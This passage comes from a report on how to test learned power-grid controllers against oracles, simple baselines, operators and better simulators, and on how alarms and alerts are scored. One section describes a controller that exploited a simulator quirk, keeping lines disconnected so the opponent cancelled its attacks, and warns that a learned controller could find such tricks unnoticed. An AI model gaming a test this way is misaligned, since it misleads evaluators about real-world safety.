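Combining at most three of 20 basic actions gives up to 1,351 layouts to simulate. The replay is necessary because the earlier steps ignore some rules. In the documentation's example, the best sequence should have earned a reward of 167 but earned only 126 because it overloaded some lines.

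An oracle of this kind can misjudge a scenario in either direction. It has advance information about line failures, so it may survive a scenario that no controller without foresight could. A successful replay therefore proves only that the scenario was survivable with foresight. According to Oracle4Grid's *Getting Started*, the tool handles only substation changes and line disconnections, so it may fail where a controller could have survived by shifting generation or discharging a battery. This makes a failed replay very weak evidence that the scenario was unsurvivable.

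Oracle4Grid also has to make assumptions about the opponent: that attack times are fixed regardless of the grid's state, and that the same layout always leads to the same attack. These assumptions are unsuitable for a test in which the controller's actions can prevent an attack.

The idea dates from the first grid competition. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, put each entry on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the oracle scores 100:

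100 × (controller − doing nothing) / (oracle − doing nothing).

The scores measured spare capacity on the lines. One of the three entries that finished all ten test scenarios averaged 72. An entry built on expert rules averaged 43 and scored −10.5 in one scenario, which is worse than doing nothing.

### Simple rules, optimisers and people

Testers can also compare a controller with simpler programs that don't look ahead. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for the AI4RealNet competition that has no learned decision rule. It uses fast approximations and an optimiser to propose actions, simulates the effect of each over the next ten minutes, and picks the one with the lowest predicted overloads and costs. The researchers ran it and three simpler programs on the same 764 week-long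 scenarios.

| Program | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Does nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 |
| An existing optimiser by itself | 70 |

A learned controller that completed 400 of these scenarios would compare well with the program that does nothing but poorly with the full controller. The table also shows that sensible-sounding actions can be harmful. The optimiser by itself failed mostly because its proposals required changes that the generators could not make. The same optimiser was one of the most useful components of the full controller, which simulates each proposal before using it.

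Rival entries in a competition can serve as references too. In the 2020 robustness track, every entry failed to finish the same nine scenarios, and Marot and colleagues treat the best entries as showing the limits of feasibility. The two best controllers of 2021 each survived 16 of 24 weeks, or 67%. They had seven failed weeks in common, so at least 17 weeks were winnable, and each controller survived 94% of those 17. The higher figure could just reflect weaknesses that both controllers shared, since an oracle might have survived some of the other seven weeks.

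Human operators are the most relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to hand a task to an AI controller. A fair comparison gives them the same information and the same time as the controller, but a week-long scenario takes them far longer to run than it takes a program. Operators can also do things the simulator may not allow, such as phoning a power plant to ask whether its gauge is frozen. If such actions help them do better, the test has exposed a gap in both the simulator and the controller.

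### How bad the failure was

Under Grid2Op's rules, losing one town counts as the same failure as losing the whole grid. The usual finer measure is energy not supplied, which is the power customers were denied multiplied by how long they went without it. The table compares three responses to an invented storm on a grid with 10,000 MW of demand.

| Response | Customers cut off | Energy not supplied | Hospital kept on |
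|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 MW for 8 hours | 4,000 MWh | No |
| Controller A | 1,000 MW for 6 hours | 6,000 MWh | Yes |
| Controller B | 10,000 MW for 12 hours | 120,000 MWh | No |

Controller B turned a local problem into a total blackout, and no company should use it in a storm like this. Controller A is harder to judge. Customers went without more energy than if it had done nothing, but it restored power to everyone two hours sooner and protected the hospital. Testers should therefore report these measures separately, because a single score would hide the trade-off between them.

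Energy not supplied also doesn't measure how outages are shared among customers. Controller A could cut off the same 1,000 MW of customers for all six hours, or six different 1,000 MW groups for an hour each, and the total would be the same. The longest time any customer goes without power, about four days in Texas in 2021, would show the difference.

Engineers need to compare the controller with doing nothing in each scenario separately. If it rescues 50 scenarios and ruins 10 that would have been fine without it, the average looks good but hides those 10.

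### Calling for help in time

A controller that predicts its own failure can warn an operator. The 2021 grid competition tested this by adding an alarm score, which made up 30% of the total. A controller could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid, and each alarm used one unit of an attention budget. The budget held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so a controller that had used it up had to wait 16 hours before its next alarm.

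Marot and colleagues considered 35 minutes' warning ideal, because the operator would have time to study the problem. An alarm in the last ten minutes was too late to count, and one more than an hour ahead was too early. A valid alarm m minutes before a blackout scored

100 × F × (1 − ((35 − m)/25)²),

where F was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 20 minutes ahead for the wrong area therefore scored 43. (The published formula leaves out the square, but the published scores fit only with it.) A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a scenario with no blackout scored 100, so that avoiding failure was always at least as good as predicting it.

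The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The scores imply that only one of these nine alarms named the right area. Some of the good timing was luck, because in two scenarios both controllers had no budget left for another alarm shortly before the blackout and would probably have raised one otherwise. Most of the missed blackouts followed an attack on a high-voltage line so quickly that the alarm came only ten minutes ahead.

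A controller that raises good alarms may still run the grid badly. In a follow-up experiment, the organisers added the same sets of alarm rules to a program that does nothing and to one that searches for the best action. With the better set, the program that does nothing raised a valid alarm in 21 of 24 scenarios, while the searching program did so in only 13. Grid failure is easy to predict when nobody tries to fix an overload. An alarm score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how well the controller runs the grid.

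### When several alarms come at once

The alarm score is misleading when several alarms reach the same operator together. Suppose each alarm takes 35 minutes to study, and four controllers, each running a different part of a grid, all raise an alarm 35 minutes before a blackout. Each alarm is within its controller's budget and scores 100, but one operator can finish only the first study in time. The second ends 35 minutes after the blackout. The shortage of helpers during the San Francisco blackout had the same cause.

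One remedy is to make all the controllers that rely on the same staff share a single budget, with each alarm occupying an operator for a realistic time. The score could then depend on whether help arrived before the blackout rather than when the controller asked for it.

The 2023 competition replaced alarms for areas with alerts for individual lines. A controller sends an alert if it expects that losing a certain line would lead to a blackout. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default rewards when an attack disconnects the line:

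| What happens in the next hour | Alert sent | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| The grid blacks out | +2 | −10 |

If p is the chance of a blackout after the attack, an alert earns 3p − 1 on average and silence earns 1 − 11p. Sending an alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. The rewards therefore encourage caution, which makes sense when a missed warning is much worse than a false one.

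If an attack takes out several lines, the score depends on the share of them that had an alert. This scoring still doesn't suit compound emergencies, because a controller may cope with losing either of two lines but not both. If it judges each line separately, it sends no alert and scores −10 when a storm takes out the pair. If it sends alerts for both lines as a precaution, it loses points every time only one fails. Alerts for pairs of lines would solve this, at least for pairs whose failures share a cause.

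The alert score affected the ranking in 2023. Artelys, the winner, reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that it scored 61 for alerts, against 49 for the runner-up. The runner-up did slightly better at running the grid and clearly better at using renewable energy.

### What grid simulators leave out

All these scores come from simulators. Grid2Op calculates power flows on an alternating-current grid and includes line limits, generator constraints and changing demand, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026). The simulator covers ordinary congestion fairly well, and the table lists what it leaves out or simplifies.

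| Part of the system | In Grid2Op | In a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel supply | No gas network | Power plants run out of gas |
| Voltage | If the power-flow calculation has no solution, the run ends | Voltage can sag for minutes while operators save part of the grid |
| Protective relays | A line disconnects after a set time above its limit, or at once if far above it | Equipment also reacts to frequency, voltage and false readings |
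| Sensors | The controller sees the true state of the grid | Gauges freeze and reserve figures go out of date |
| Operators | Absent, apart from alarms and alerts | People order load shedding and phone each other |

A run ends when the first customers lose power, so testers can't measure energy not supplied or time to recovery unless they change the rules and model what happens next.

Marchesini and colleagues, who built the RL2Grid suite, call it only a first step and list several ways it is unrealistic. Real grids can have thousands of nodes, while the suite's largest has 118 substations, and its data are synthetic. Some simplifications make the controller's job too easy. For example, real operators can't connect every piece of equipment in a substation to every busbar, the metal bar that joins equipment. Real operators also try to prevent overheating at all costs, whereas the simulator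 lets a line overload for a while and then disconnects it. The researchers would also like future suites to replace the random opponent with tests of the loss of each component, or with an adversary designed for the controller under test.

A controller can also do well by exploiting a quirk of the simulator. In the AI4RealNet competition, the opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of the region's attackable lines is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this and had their controller keep one such line disconnected in each region. Over the 764 scenarios, the controller faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when they switched this trick off. It still completed 679 scenarios without the trick, so most of its success didn't depend on it. But in a real ice storm, having one line out of service would not protect the rest of the region. The researchers disclosed the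 trick and measured its effect, but a learned controller could discover a similar one without anybody noticing.

### Evidence from better simulators and real hardware

The 2023 competition had a separate track that moved controllers to a more realistic simulator. Artelys' controller scored 66.2 on the original simulator and 61.7 on the new one. After retraining on a few scenarios from the new simulator, it scored 63.3, regaining about a third of the loss. This result is encouraging, but both simulators are still simplifications, and Artelys was reporting on its own product.

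Tests with physical equipment have been narrower. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), researchers connected a learned driving controller to a real steering mechanism while a computer simulated the car and the road. Over 500 runs, the controller performed almost as well as in pure simulation. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a controller for an experimental fusion device. Before deploying it on hardware, the researchers added sensor noise and a two-millisecond delay together in simulation, and the controller kept the plasma within safe limits.

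For power grids, *SafePowerGraph-HIL* (Ma and Ghamizi, 2025) sent data in real time from a simulated nine-node grid to a learned model that estimates the grid's state but doesn't control it. None of these tests shows how a learned controller would run a real transmission grid in an emergency.

### Replays, hardware and drills

Replaying a recorded emergency is a good first check of a simulator. Testers feed in the weather, the equipment failures and the operators' actions, then compare the simulated flows and frequency with the recording. For the Texas outage, a suitable simulator should show the frequency falling faster for each 100 MW lost as the night went on. Grid2Op's five-minute steps are far too long to capture this.

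Testers should replace the operators with the controller only after the simulator has passed this check. Once the controller acts differently from the operators, testers can no longer use the recording to confirm what would have happened next and have to rely on the simulator.

Grid companies already replay disturbances to check their models. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, note that NERC has found cases in which simulations did not reproduce the oscillations in a real disturbance. In their own simulation of 20 generators, the frequency settles in about three seconds in one version of the grid but swings for more than eight in another, which has less damping and weaker connections. An operator whose model resembled the first version would not expect the swings to last that long.

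Mukherjee and colleagues propose keeping the physical model and training a neural network on recorded disturbances to correct its errors. They tested this only on simulated grids. The method should help with events like those in the recordings, but a correction learned from mild disturbances may be wrong in a severe one. AI weather models were similarly wrong about cyclones stronger than any in their training data.

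Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real equipment, such as a relay or the controller's own computer, to a simulated grid. They can reveal delays and unexpected relay behaviour that a pure simulation omits. But the simulation has to run in real time, so a three-day freeze takes three days to test. These tests are better suited to the few worst minutes that a faster search has already found.

Drills can test how staff respond to the controller's alarms during a simulated emergency, with testers timing each response. This would show whether 35 minutes is a realistic warning time and how many alarms one operator can handle at once. Because staff know that a drill is coming and a company can run only a few a year, drills are better for finding a badly designed procedure than for estimating failure rates.

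### What to do after a failed test

The comparisons show which remedies have a chance of working.

| What survived the same scenario | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, including the oracle | The grid is too weak, or the oracle had too few actions | Add reserve or plan the load shedding |
| Only the oracle | The controller needed to prepare earlier | Improve forecasts, or hand over sooner |
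| An optimiser or simple rule | The controller made an avoidable mistake | Retrain it |
| Doing nothing | The controller caused the failure | Stop it from acting in these conditions |

In the example with ten scenarios, the controller failed seven, and the oracle survived three of those. Retraining could fix at most those three, unless the oracle missed a solution to one of the other four.

Retraining needs no new equipment, and a controller that learns to leave more spare capacity may improve in many emergencies at once. However, retraining can create new failures. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues added one component to their controller, it completed 43 scenarios that it had previously failed but failed 19 that it had previously completed. A policy they trained to choose actions directly did worse after training than before. Engineers should therefore repeat the whole suite after retraining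 and include scenarios the controller has never seen.

Restricting the controller is quicker. A company could, for example, switch it off below −5°C or whenever two lines are out. This is the safest choice when using the controller is worse than having none. But operators then lose its help in the hardest hours, and they have had less practice because they relied on it the rest of the time. The switch-off also has to happen before the emergency has developed, while there is still time to hand over calmly.

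Extra reserve helps any controller, and it may be the only remedy for a scenario that no controller can handle. It is expensive, though, and it helps less if the new equipment shares a weakness with the old. On the coldest day of the invented grid described earlier, 22 of the 80 gas-fired generators were out and the grid was short of 6,500 MW. If new gas-fired generators failed at the same rate, the grid would need about 9,000 MW of them to close the gap. Batteries or connections to a region with milder weather might be a better choice.

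Handing control to operators earlier gives them more time to think and may require changing only a threshold. But it produces more false alarms, and in a compound emergency many of them could reach the same few people at once. It also does not help with a blackout that follows a line failure within ten minutes, unless the controller warns operators before the line fails. Earlier handover should be tested in a drill with several simultaneous alarms before anyone decides to rely on it.

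A company should decide before the test what result would trigger a remedy, whichever remedy it prefers. Otherwise it may set a bad result aside, as ERCOT did with its worst winter scenario in 2020. The temptation will be greater with a controller, because the company will already have paid for it.
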